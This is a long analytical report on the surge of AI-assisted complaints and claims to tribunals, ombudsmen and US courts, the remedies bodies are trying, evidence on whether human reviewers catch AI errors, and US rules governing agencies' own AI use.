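The tribunal's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, thinks AI is the main cause of the growth in claims. Dismissal claims used to rise and fall with the labour market, but Hatcher (2026), in *President's statement*, observed that this link had broken down at roughly the time popular AI tools appeared, and that AI-generated language was widespread in applications. HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* reports him as saying that the growth came from traditional types of claim, such as unfair dismissal. This counts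 against another possible explanation, that the government has widened the tribunal's powers since 2022.

This is a reasonable inference, but it doesn't measure how many of the extra claims AI caused. In a survey of 408 applicants commissioned by the tribunal, about 40% had used generative AI to prepare or manage their case, according to HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases* (2026). Tribunal members reported signs of AI use by at least one side in 50% to 75% of their cases.

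We can use the survey to test Hatcher's conclusion. If filings rise from 100 to 170 and 40% of the 170 come from people who used AI, those people account for 68 filings. For AI to explain more than half of the 70 extra filings, at least 36 of the 68 must be from people who would not have filed without it. That is possible, but it is a lot, since many people who use a chatbot to write a claim would have made one anyway. Even if all 68 were filed only because of AI, they would not account for the whole increase. The true share of AI users may be higher than 40%, because some applicants may not have wanted to admit using AI and others may have asked a chatbot whether to claim but written the application themselves.

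The researchers also looked at how AI leads to more claims. According to Wolters Kluwer (2026), it gives people a step-by-step guide and an estimate of their chances, and it directs those who cannot claim unfair dismissal towards another type of claim. Hatcher warns that the estimates can be too optimistic.

QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals 'perfect storm' as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026) reports that the tribunal's workload has grown by 75% in three years and that it must cut its budget by about 11%. If that meant 11% fewer staff hours, the tribunal would have to roughly halve the time it spends on each case. It hopes to save on rent, so the effect on staff may be smaller. iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports that the tribunal has already begun to miss its target for decisions within 12 weeks. Hatcher said that it had become harder to identify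 and dispose of weak cases quickly. One likely reason is that a weak claim written by AI can look like a strong one.

### What American court records show

Records from US federal courts, which are not regulators, allow a better test because researchers can read the filings. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil cases filed between fiscal years 2008 and 2025. The share in which the plaintiff had no lawyer rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after it. This share had been rising by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before the release, compared with about 3 points a year afterwards.

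Average total filings per quarter rose by only 2.9%, because cases with lawyers fell slightly while cases without lawyers rose from 4,152 to 6,423. A court that counted only total filings would have missed this change, which matters because people without lawyers often need more help from staff.

Cohen-Sasson collected 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers in two categories, including civil rights, where their share had grown sharply. He scored the text for signs of AI drafting, set the threshold using complaints written before ChatGPT, and subtracted the share of those earlier complaints that had crossed it by chance. By this measure, 13.9% of later complaints written without a standard court form showed signs of AI drafting.

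That seems too small to explain the whole rise, since the extra filings make up about 35% of all later filings by people without lawyers. But the method can miss AI text that someone has edited, and it can't detect cases where someone asked a chatbot whether to sue but wrote the complaint alone. Cohen-Sasson does not claim that AI caused the increase, but the study shows that AI-style drafting is now common in these complaints. Most complaints bodies don't have comparable evidence.

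### Growth that officials blame on AI

Ombudsmen report some of the largest increases, but these usually have several possible causes. The European Ombudsman (2026), who handles complaints about EU institutions, believes part of the rise came from AI tools suggesting the office to people who asked for help. AI may have brought in people who then wrote their own complaints. At Britain's Property Ombudsman, a new tenancy law and greater awareness of consumer rights also contributed, according to Loc (2026) in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*.

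The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) told Capital Brief that it was seeing more AI-generated complaints, some with legal arguments that did not apply in Australia. But AFCA (2026) had earlier linked part of the growth in complaints in 2025 to large collapses in the financial advice sector. The figures for Britain's Housing Ombudsman and the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau come from *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article on the work of Schmitz and colleagues.

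| Body | Change in complaints | Other causes reported |
|---|---|---|
| European Ombudsman | 2,264 in 2024 to 3,490 in 2025 (up 54%) | None named, but the office attributes only part of the rise to AI |
| UK Property Ombudsman | Up more than 50% from the first half of 2024 to the first half of 2026 | New tenancy law, greater awareness |
| AFCA | More than 30,000 in the first quarter of 2026 (up 23% in a year) | Collapses in the financial advice sector |
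| UK Housing Ombudsman | 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025 | None given |
| US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Fivefold rise over the same period | None given |

None of these counts shows how many complaints would have arrived without AI. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales also had a record year, which its head saw as a sign of pressure on public services. PHSO, the ombudsman for the National Health Service in England and for UK government departments, lists AI as a cause of rising demand, alongside failures in public services and greater public awareness.

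Schmitz and colleagues made the widest search for such cases. They used language models to search public services in 12 countries and checked the results by hand. They kept a case only if there was a plausible way for AI to make filing easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or other reputable source attributing the change to AI. Of 2,288 candidates, 84 qualified. They include information requests in Australia, objections to property valuations in the Netherlands and comments on local planning in Britain. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025, with some letters running to more than 4,000 pages.

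So many separate reports make it unlikely that all these officials are mistaken. But this method could find only services where someone had already blamed AI, so it can't show how common the problem is. The study does not support the Ukrainian article's claim that filings in most of the 84 cases were flat until 2022 and then rose, because only 25 of the cases have yearly figures and some of the increases began before ChatGPT.

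### Writing for a machine reader

Schmitz and colleagues found that in 21 of the 84 cases, governments had introduced AI tools in response, mostly for a single step. In some cases both sides now use AI, so people who file have a reason to think about how a machine will read their documents.

Drug manufacturers are already building AI tools to check their submissions before the FDA sees them, Turow reports, and FDA officials have told companies to expect the agency to apply AI to what they file. A general counsel at the same conference said that companies were also using AI to review their advertising. As the FDA connects its Elsa assistant to more of its data, Elsa will have access to more of what companies file.

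Companies can save themselves and reviewers time by checking an application with AI before submitting it. If a company's tool detects that a table of side effects disagrees with the text, the company can correct it before a reviewer has to ask. But a company could also change the wording without fixing the underlying weakness, running draft after draft through its tool until the tool flags nothing. The FDA sees only the last draft, and its own AI might then flag fewer problems even though the evidence is no better. There is no public evidence that companies do this, but they have an obvious incentive to.

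A reviewing body may require applicants to submit documents in a format its AI can read. The Fair Work Commission is developing an AI assistant to check workplace agreements between employers and staff before a tribunal member considers them. It will compare clauses and flag possible problems for specialist staff. For this to work, the tribunal plans to require a digital original of each agreement rather than a scan of a paper copy. This is a small burden for a large employer with a Word file, but a similar rule for individual complaints would be harder on someone whose evidence is a handwritten roster.

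The FDA also uses AI to organise and categorise public comments on its guidance documents. This delegates fairly little to the software if officials still read the comments. But AI also makes it easy to send hundreds of versions of the same comment, and the FDA's software may put a letter that raises an original technical objection in the same group. An official who reads only a few comments from each group could miss that letter. The FDA could reduce this risk by having staff read the comments that least resemble the others in their group.

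In Britain, some authorities use AI to analyse sentiment in comments on local plans. This helps show how people feel, but it can obscure their reasons. If 500 residents say they dislike a housing scheme and one explains that the site floods, planners most need to read the comment about flooding.

Using AI to write long submissions and then to summarise them can also waste effort on both sides. Harris (2026), in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, describes professional representatives who sent Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service more than 200 pages in reply to a six-page provisional decision. The ombudsman could use AI to reduce the 200 pages to one, but it would take less work, and carry less risk of losing the relevant fact, if the representative wrote one page in the first place.

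### Who the new filers are

Some of the extra cases come from eligible people who might not otherwise have applied. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments tolerate or deliberately keep complicated procedures because they stop people from claiming. Britain's welfare department, for example, bases its benefit budgets partly on past take-up. When AI helps more eligible people apply, the extra cost comes from paying benefits that the law already promised.

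Harris, the Financial Ombudsman Service's chief operating officer, says AI can help people who struggle with language or literacy, and some people with neurodevelopmental conditions. Clear, accurate submissions also help staff find the main issue faster. In a small sample of cases, up to a third of replies to the service's initial assessments appeared to be largely AI-written, and some were helpful. Others took staff a long time to check because AI can invent laws and past decisions.

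*What does the FWC's new AI guidance mean?* (McNamara, 2026) describes a worker without a lawyer who used AI to build his case at the Fair Work Commission and won. One success doesn't show how people usually fare. In the American study, the complaints that looked AI-written more often came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, so they were not just the work of a few habitual litigants. But these complaints were no more likely to win than the others, and courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others.

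The public can still benefit from easier filing when dismissal rates rise, but how much depends on whether the body can decide the extra cases. Suppose that 30% of the 1,000 monthly cases in the earlier example were valid, and that the share falls to 25% when filings reach 1,400. The number of valid cases still rises, from 300 to 350 a month. But the body can decide only 1,260 cases a month, so if it takes them in order, it upholds about 315. Most of the additional people with valid claims join the queue, and everyone waits longer.

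More cases can also expose an agency's mistakes. Australia's Robodebt scheme continued partly because few people appealed, and the department could lose those cases without ending it. Thousands of losses would have been much harder to ignore. The error in Robodebt was simple enough that a chatbot could probably have helped many recipients explain it, although AI can be wrong about the law.

### Fees

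The best-measured remedy is a fee. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service charges professional representatives £250 for each complaint they bring on a consumer's behalf, after ten free cases a year. It credits back £175 if the complaint succeeds, according to Finance Connect. Consumers who complain for themselves pay nothing. Representatives brought 37,100 cases in one quarter and 4,300 in the same quarter a year later.

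The Financial Ombudsman Service received 46,300 complaints of all kinds between July and September 2025, down from 73,700 a year earlier, and it was more likely to investigate and uphold the cases that representatives still brought. It had good reason to focus on representatives. Its own figures show that in 2024–25, before the fee, it upheld about 27% of their cases, compared with 37% of those that consumers brought themselves.

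The fee wasn't the only reason the total fell. The financial regulator also paused the handling of complaints about commission on car loans, which FStech's *Complaints to Financial Ombudsman fall to lowest level in two years* gives as another reason for the decline. But the cases that representatives brought fell by more than the total did, so consumers must have brought more cases themselves, which is reassuring about their access to the ombudsman.

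A fee can still shut out good claims, because it deters small claims as well as weak ones. If a representative takes 20% of what the consumer wins, a successful £1,000 claim earns the representative £125, which is £200 minus the £75 of the fee that the ombudsman keeps. A failed claim costs the representative £250. The representative therefore needs at least a two in three chance of success to break even, so a claim with an even chance is not worth bringing. On a £5,000 claim, a chance of just over one in five is enough. People with small claims must therefore manage alone, perhaps with a chatbot, and the fee does not discourage them from using one.

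Charging individuals would discourage them from filing, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for information requests because of AI-generated ones. But Schmitz and colleagues warn that fees deter poorer people most, and in many places charging for a benefit application is illegal. A refundable fee doesn't fully solve this, because applicants still need the money up front.

### Shorter filings and known filers

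Length limits deal with the reading time that AI adds. Brennan (2026) reports in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission* that Ireland's data protection regulator asks people to "submit something short and to the point". South Africa's financial ombud receives complaints of more than 100 pages, some citing cases that do not exist. Its head says the most effective complaints are often a clear account of what happened with supporting emails or statements, according to EWN's *AI-generated complaints creating new challenges for financial ombuds in South Africa*.

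A strict length limit could hurt people with complicated cases, who may not know which facts matter and might cut the wrong ones. It would also do little to reduce the number of filings, since AI can write a short complaint as easily as a long one. A sensible compromise is to limit the opening summary to a page or two and let people attach evidence, which staff can ask about if they need to.

Identity checks instead let a body limit how many requests each person makes and stop one campaigner from posing as thousands of people. Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding digital identity to the services most at risk. But checks don't help much when thousands of real people each file one claim, which seems to be the more common pattern. They can also exclude people without the right documents and may deter workers who want to report an employer anonymously. Japan has blocked some submissions to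 a consultation by internet address, a cruder method that can also block other people who share the connection.

### Disclosure

Since 20 October 2026, the Fair Work Commission has required people who prepare documents with generative AI to say so and explain how they used it. They must also check that the facts and legal references are correct, and they can't use another AI tool to do this, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims with new Guidance* (2026). Witnesses must confirm that their statement reflects their own knowledge and words. Lawyers and other professional representatives must add links to every case they cite. If someone breaks the rules, the Commission may give the document less weight, order them to pay costs or dismiss the case.

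The links seem the most useful part because staff can quickly check whether a case exists, no matter who or what wrote the document. Disclosure is hard to enforce because someone who rewrites a chatbot's draft in their own words may leave no trace of it. The applicants most willing to admit using AI may also be the careful ones. The tribunal's research found that people were more willing to disclose if they believed it would not count against them, and the tribunal has promised that disclosure alone won't affect how it judges a document.

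The law firm Hall & Wilcox makes the more basic objection that the rules apply when someone prepares a document, but AI has its greatest influence earlier, when people decide whether to claim. The rules could therefore make filings more accurate without greatly reducing their number. It is too early to tell, because the rules have been in force for only a few weeks.

### Forms and triage

Structured forms replace an open letter with specific questions, such as when the person was dismissed and what reason the employer gave. Staff or software can then quickly see whether the person filed in time. The Fair Work Commission already receives about 73% of dismissal applications through its online portal. It wants to raise this to nearly 99% and withdraw the paper forms, except for people who need them for accessibility reasons.

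Forms are probably the best long-term remedy, because they can help honest applicants as well as staff. But a form fits common cases better than unusual ones, and someone whose problem is not listed may give up or choose the wrong box. Schmitz and colleagues note that larger redesigns can take years and often need new legislation. Short answers also make AI use much harder to recognise, although this matters less if the answers are accurate.

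Triage means sorting cases early so that staff can handle each one appropriately. In a Fair Work Commission pilot, experienced staff try to contact both sides within 14 days, explain the law and settle the dispute informally. Early results suggest that many cases can end quickly, sometimes before the employer has to file a response. The tribunal has not published a comparison with similar cases outside the pilot. Quick endings can also be unfair, for example if a worker drops a good claim after a discouraging phone call.

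Using AI to sort the cases would be cheaper than using experienced staff. But people who write badly and have no chatbot to help them could be especially likely to be ranked at the bottom, even if their claims are valid. As with inspections and audits, staff would need to check some low-ranked cases at random, which is hard to justify when there is a backlog.

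## Do officials catch the AI's mistakes?

Regulators answer most worries about AI by saying that a person checks its output, as the FDA does for Elsa and the ECB does for Heimdall. That person can accept a wrong output or overrule a right one, and researchers have measured both errors. Few of their studies took place inside regulators, so the closest evidence comes from civil servants, police officers, law students and doctors.

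### Do officials defer to algorithms?

The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands on how people treat algorithmic advice in public decisions. Participants judging teachers saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more often than the human expert, which is evidence against the idea that people trust machines too much.

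The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It is a problem for oversight because a checker who shares a tool's bias is least likely to correct it where it does the most harm.

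The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. They did not favour the algorithm over a human expert either, and they showed no selective adherence. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public in other ways. The comparison with a human expert also doesn't show that anyone caught the errors, since people may trust both too much.

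Dutch police officers behaved more like the participants in the second experiment. In *‘Just like I thought’*, officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends where to police. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Officers who judge recommendations this way can reject bad ones, but they won't correct their own mistaken hunches when the system is right.

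The most encouraging evidence comes from a real workplace, the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some calls, so *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) could compare how staff treated right and wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account, whereas the Dutch officials who received flagged benefit files did not know why the model had selected those files.

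### Checking what a language model produces

The test closest to a regulator's document review comes from a court. When someone doesn't respond to a debt claim in Los Angeles, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff must check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the court to build an AI assistant for this check, described in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. It recommends whether to treat each requirement as met and quotes the passages it relied on.

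The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the others, and took 26% less time.

The improvement came more from raising fewer false alarms than from catching more bad cases. Eleven of the reviews in each group involved a defect that should have stopped the judgment. Students with the assistant caught nine, and those without it caught eight. Students with the assistant were much better at noticing that a creditor had asked for more than the original claim allowed (17 of 18, compared with 11), but slightly worse at spotting problems with the debtor's address (12 of 19, compared with 13). They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted a few on points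 that students working alone got right.

A trial with deliberate errors had a worse result. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the rest scored 84.9%. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

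The doctors who received some flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. That average understates the effect of the flawed advice, because it includes three cases where the advice was sound. If these doctors did as well as the other group on those three, they got only about 62% right on the other three.

The trial had no group without AI, so some of that gap may come from lacking good advice rather than from believing bad advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below a no-AI baseline.

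As with Elsa, a citation can be real and still not support the answer. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might give a plausible answer and cite a real case that does not support it, and a lawyer would discover this only by reading the case.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested how well five AI models could do this kind of reading, using 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs in which they had inserted errors. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4% of the errors, but its score on a measure that also counts false alarms implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were right. Newer models probably do better, but all five struggled with the subtler errors.

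Outside experiments, people may rely on AI less than these results suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in ordinary medical practice, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. The researchers could hardly tell the two sets apart, so the doctors with the chatbot had probably not just copied it. But the comparison does not show whether the doctors would have noticed a mistake by the AI.

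### How many errors survive

If a tool is wrong in a share e of its outputs and staff catch a share d of those errors, the share of outputs with an error that staff missed is e(1 − d). The table applies this formula to 1,000 outputs.

| Tool's error rate | Share of errors staff catch | Errors before checking | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 100 | 20 |
| 10% | 50% | 100 | 50 |
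| 2% | 80% | 20 | 4 |
| 2% | 20% | 20 | 16 |

Suppose an agency replaces a tool that is wrong 10% of the time with one that is wrong 2% of the time. Its staff now rarely see an error, and they catch only 20% of them, down from 80%. For every 1,000 cases, the tool's errors fall from 100 to 20, but the number that reach the public falls only from 20 to 16.

Staff can also add errors by changing correct outputs. If they wrongly change a share w of these, the total error rate becomes e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w. Suppose staff review 1,000 outputs from the 2% tool, catching 80% of the errors but wrongly changing 3% of the correct outputs. They leave 4 of the original errors and add about 29 new ones, for a total of about 33, compared with 20 if the agency had left the outputs alone.

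Something like this may have happened in the Los Angeles study on one requirement, that the creditor's final request match the original claim. The assistant alone was right 93% of the time and students using it were right 91%, a difference small enough to be chance. On the other six requirements, students using the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on what they read. Suppose 100 summaries each omit an important side effect, and the first reviewer catches 70 of the omissions. A second reviewer who reads only the summaries will probably miss nearly all of the other 30, while one who reads the original documents and independently catches 70% of them will miss nine.

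### Do reviewers lose the skill?

Checking may also get worse if people stop practising the work themselves. The best-known evidence comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

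The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study was observational, and other things may have changed at the same time.

One of them was workload. The computer scientist Venet Osmani pointed out to Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 once the AI was in use. Busier doctors may miss more. The patients examined without AI may also have been less likely to have adenomas, because more than half of the later examinations used AI and nobody assigned patients to it at random.

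A Norwegian trial found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one.

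| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The Norwegian study was not randomised either, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest decline. But each doctor went through all three phases, over a much longer period than in Poland.

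Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the researchers in Norway had taken it away. The Polish doctors may have kept their skill but been less attentive when switching between working with and without AI. HMP Global Learning Network quotes Budzyń and colleagues on a possible negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour".

AI might even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved trainees' later examinations, though they studied only six endoscopists.

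These findings are a weak guide to how AI will affect people who review documents. When AI draws a box around something on an endoscopist's screen, the doctor is still watching the whole examination. A drug reviewer who reads only a summary may never see the trial report, which could damage skill more because the reviewer gets no practice at reading one. Athni calls this risk "regulatory deskilling". The prediction is reasonable, but nobody seems to have measured the effect at a regulator.

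Regulators could fairly easily measure whether reviewers are losing skill by having them handle one file in 20 without AI and comparing the quality of those reviews from year to year. This would also keep the reviewers in practice. An agency that starts after several years of heavy AI use will have no earlier results to compare with.

### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that rules requiring a human check can make things worse. It examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on government use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise officials' discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

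His first claim is that people can't do what these policies expect of them. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain people the tool recommended releasing. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Training and explicit instructions to verify the output do not remove automation bias, and the later trial of doctors in Pakistan is consistent with this.

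The second claim is that a human check makes flawed tools seem more legitimate than they are and shifts the blame for their errors. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, despite having already admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had made a bad mistake, but senior officials had chosen to give them the system.

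Green makes a similar point about a 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. Green argues that the score is useless if the judge would have imposed the same sentence anyway, and that if it changes the sentence, the judge has relied on a tool the court did not fully trust. This argument is slightly too simple, because a judge can give a score some weight without letting it determine the sentence. But people often don't notice how much an algorithm has influenced them, so a judge may not be able to keep that weight small.

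Green would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and get democratic approval.

People sometimes do catch errors, as the Allegheny staff did, though Green, who cites that study, considers it an exception. Much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can verify when making the decision. The law students in Los Angeles, by contrast, were checking facts they could find on a page, such as the date of a debtor's last payment. Green's argument is therefore stronger against risk scores than against tools that find and quote documents. Elsa's summaries fall in between, because their omissions are hard to check.

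Officials also miss errors when they work without AI. In a random sample of 92 cases, the Los Angeles court had rejected none for the reasons the researchers examined, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. An imperfect AI tool may therefore improve on review without AI, even if the officials checking it miss some of its mistakes.

Green could accept this, because he wants agencies to run experiments like the one in Los Angeles. The remaining disagreement is over whether an agency may adopt a tool before it has such evidence, which most agencies still lack. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that no body of evidence supports even the existing duties to check AI in legal work.

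### What makes checking work

Staff at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes checking each case, which may have 55 pages. For 30,000 requests a year, that takes 2,000 hours. Giving them the ten minutes that the students had would take 5,000 hours, which would require roughly two more full-time employees. That seems affordable for the largest trial court in the United States. But managers may instead respond to a faster tool by assigning more cases. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey in several countries, advises employers to track workload and wellbeing as well as output.

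The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling data and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took a little extra work. An agency encourages its staff to accept an AI's output if accepting takes one click and rejecting means filling in a form.

Access to the source helps more than an explanation does. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students, in which AI that highlighted the relevant passages of a legal complaint cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work. A quotation gives people something to check, while an explanation of a model's reasoning can make them trust a wrong answer. The Los Angeles assistant first extracts quotations, and software then discards any it cannot find in the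 file. This prevents invented quotations, but the assistant can still leave out relevant passages.

Officials also need the authority to disagree with the tool and a reason to use that authority. An official who wrongly overrules the tool has to explain why, while one who accepts a wrong output can say that the tool recommended it. Managers can make this fairer by asking officials to give reasons in a sample of cases where they overruled the tool and a sample where they accepted its output. That should also improve how well officials check the tool, since research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that people show less automation bias when they are accountable to others.

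The most direct way to find out whether staff catch errors is to plant some. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to scans of passengers' bags. A regulator could slip a false citation or a missing side effect into a few AI-written summaries, count how many its staff catch, and correct any they miss before anyone acts on them. It should pool results across reviewers, because a reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%. If a team catches 140 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 63% to 76%.

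Planted errors may also keep people alert. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. The survey can't establish whether finding fabrications led students to check more, since students who check more also find more fabrications.

Agencies should record how often staff overrule the tool, but that number alone doesn't show whether staff are catching its mistakes. Suppose a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs and staff overrule it 50 times. If only 20 of those decisions are right, 30 of the original errors remain and staff have added 30 new ones, even though the number of overrules matches the number of errors. To check how many mistakes staff catch, someone has to work out the right answer independently for a sample of cases, including some where staff agreed with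 the tool. This can be difficult when the question is whether a decision was fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that without an agreed right answer, it is hard to establish that automation bias influenced the checker.

An agency can keep these records only for tools it controls. According to *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini dominate in the public sector, largely because individual workers started using them on their own. If an official pastes a file into a personal chatbot account, the agency may have no record of what the AI wrote or whether the official changed it.

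## The laws that bind regulators' own AI

Suppose a regulator uses a risk-scoring model to choose which people and firms to investigate. In the United States, the main rules for such a model come from a White House memorandum, which the government enforces against itself. The European Union has laws that people can rely on in court, but its AI law does not yet apply to these models and leaves out most tax work. Britain has no general AI law, so the model falls under data protection law, equality law and a transparency policy.

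### The White House memorandum

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It applies to almost all federal agencies, including independent regulators. OMB directs agencies to adopt AI faster, but sets extra duties for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety.

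OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, such as detecting fraud in government services, deciding whether someone keeps a benefit, and assessing the risk posed by individuals in law enforcement. Tax audits are not on OMB's list, but the IRS (2026) added them to its own in February, presuming that AI is high-impact if it "informs or influences" whether a taxpayer faces an audit. A model that picks factories for inspection is a less clear case, because OMB's list includes "food safety mechanisms" but not inspections in general.

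Before using a high-impact model, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs, expected benefits and possible harm to privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the model must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the model in use, train the staff who work with it and provide suitable human oversight. It must also take feedback from the public and, where appropriate, offer the people affected a prompt human review and a chance to appeal. These duties are similar to the ones the FDA proposes for drug companies' models, except that an agency, unlike a drug company, does not have to convince an outside regulator.

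Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the duties if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a duty if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and review it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

The memorandum doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it wouldn't have covered Robodebt's formula, even though that formula did more harm than most of the AI models agencies now use.

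Later orders have added to M-25-21 without replacing it. According to GovExec (2025), a December 2025 memorandum requires language models in federal agencies to be accurate and free of ideological bias, and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. The memorandum could affect an assistant like Elsa but matters little for a model that only produces risk scores.

### What counts as "a principal basis"

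An agency can avoid the extra duties by deciding that the AI's output is not a principal basis for any decision. The FDA's parent department, HHS, listed nearly 450 uses of AI for 2025 and classified two as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* One checks the identity of adults who want to care for unaccompanied migrant children, and the other is for Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. Neither is an FDA tool. High-impact uses made up 36% of the Justice Department's inventory and 59% of the Department of Veterans Affairs'.

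HHS had presumed 13 other uses to be high-impact, then decided they were not. One pulls details about parents from notices about children separated from them at the border. The department reasoned that the tool only extracts key facts and that its output is not a principal basis for a decision. That may be right, but Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that outsiders get only two sentences of justification and can't tell whether the department is applying the definition of high-impact faithfully.

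The government's personnel office made the best case for a narrow reading in an August 2026 memo on hiring. It argued that AI output generally isn't a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result, because that review then justifies the decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the office wanted to help "overly cautious" agencies that treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions, but pointed out that an AI recommendation can strongly affect who gets the job without being subject to the safeguards.

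The personnel office's argument is weaker for a model that chooses whom to investigate. An official can independently review each file the model selects, and that review can justify a penalty. But nobody reviews the files the model leaves out, so the official's work can't justify choosing these people over others. The score is often the main basis for that choice, and sometimes the only one. OMB's wording also supports a broader reading. It refers to "a" principal basis, which leaves room for others, and says that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it.

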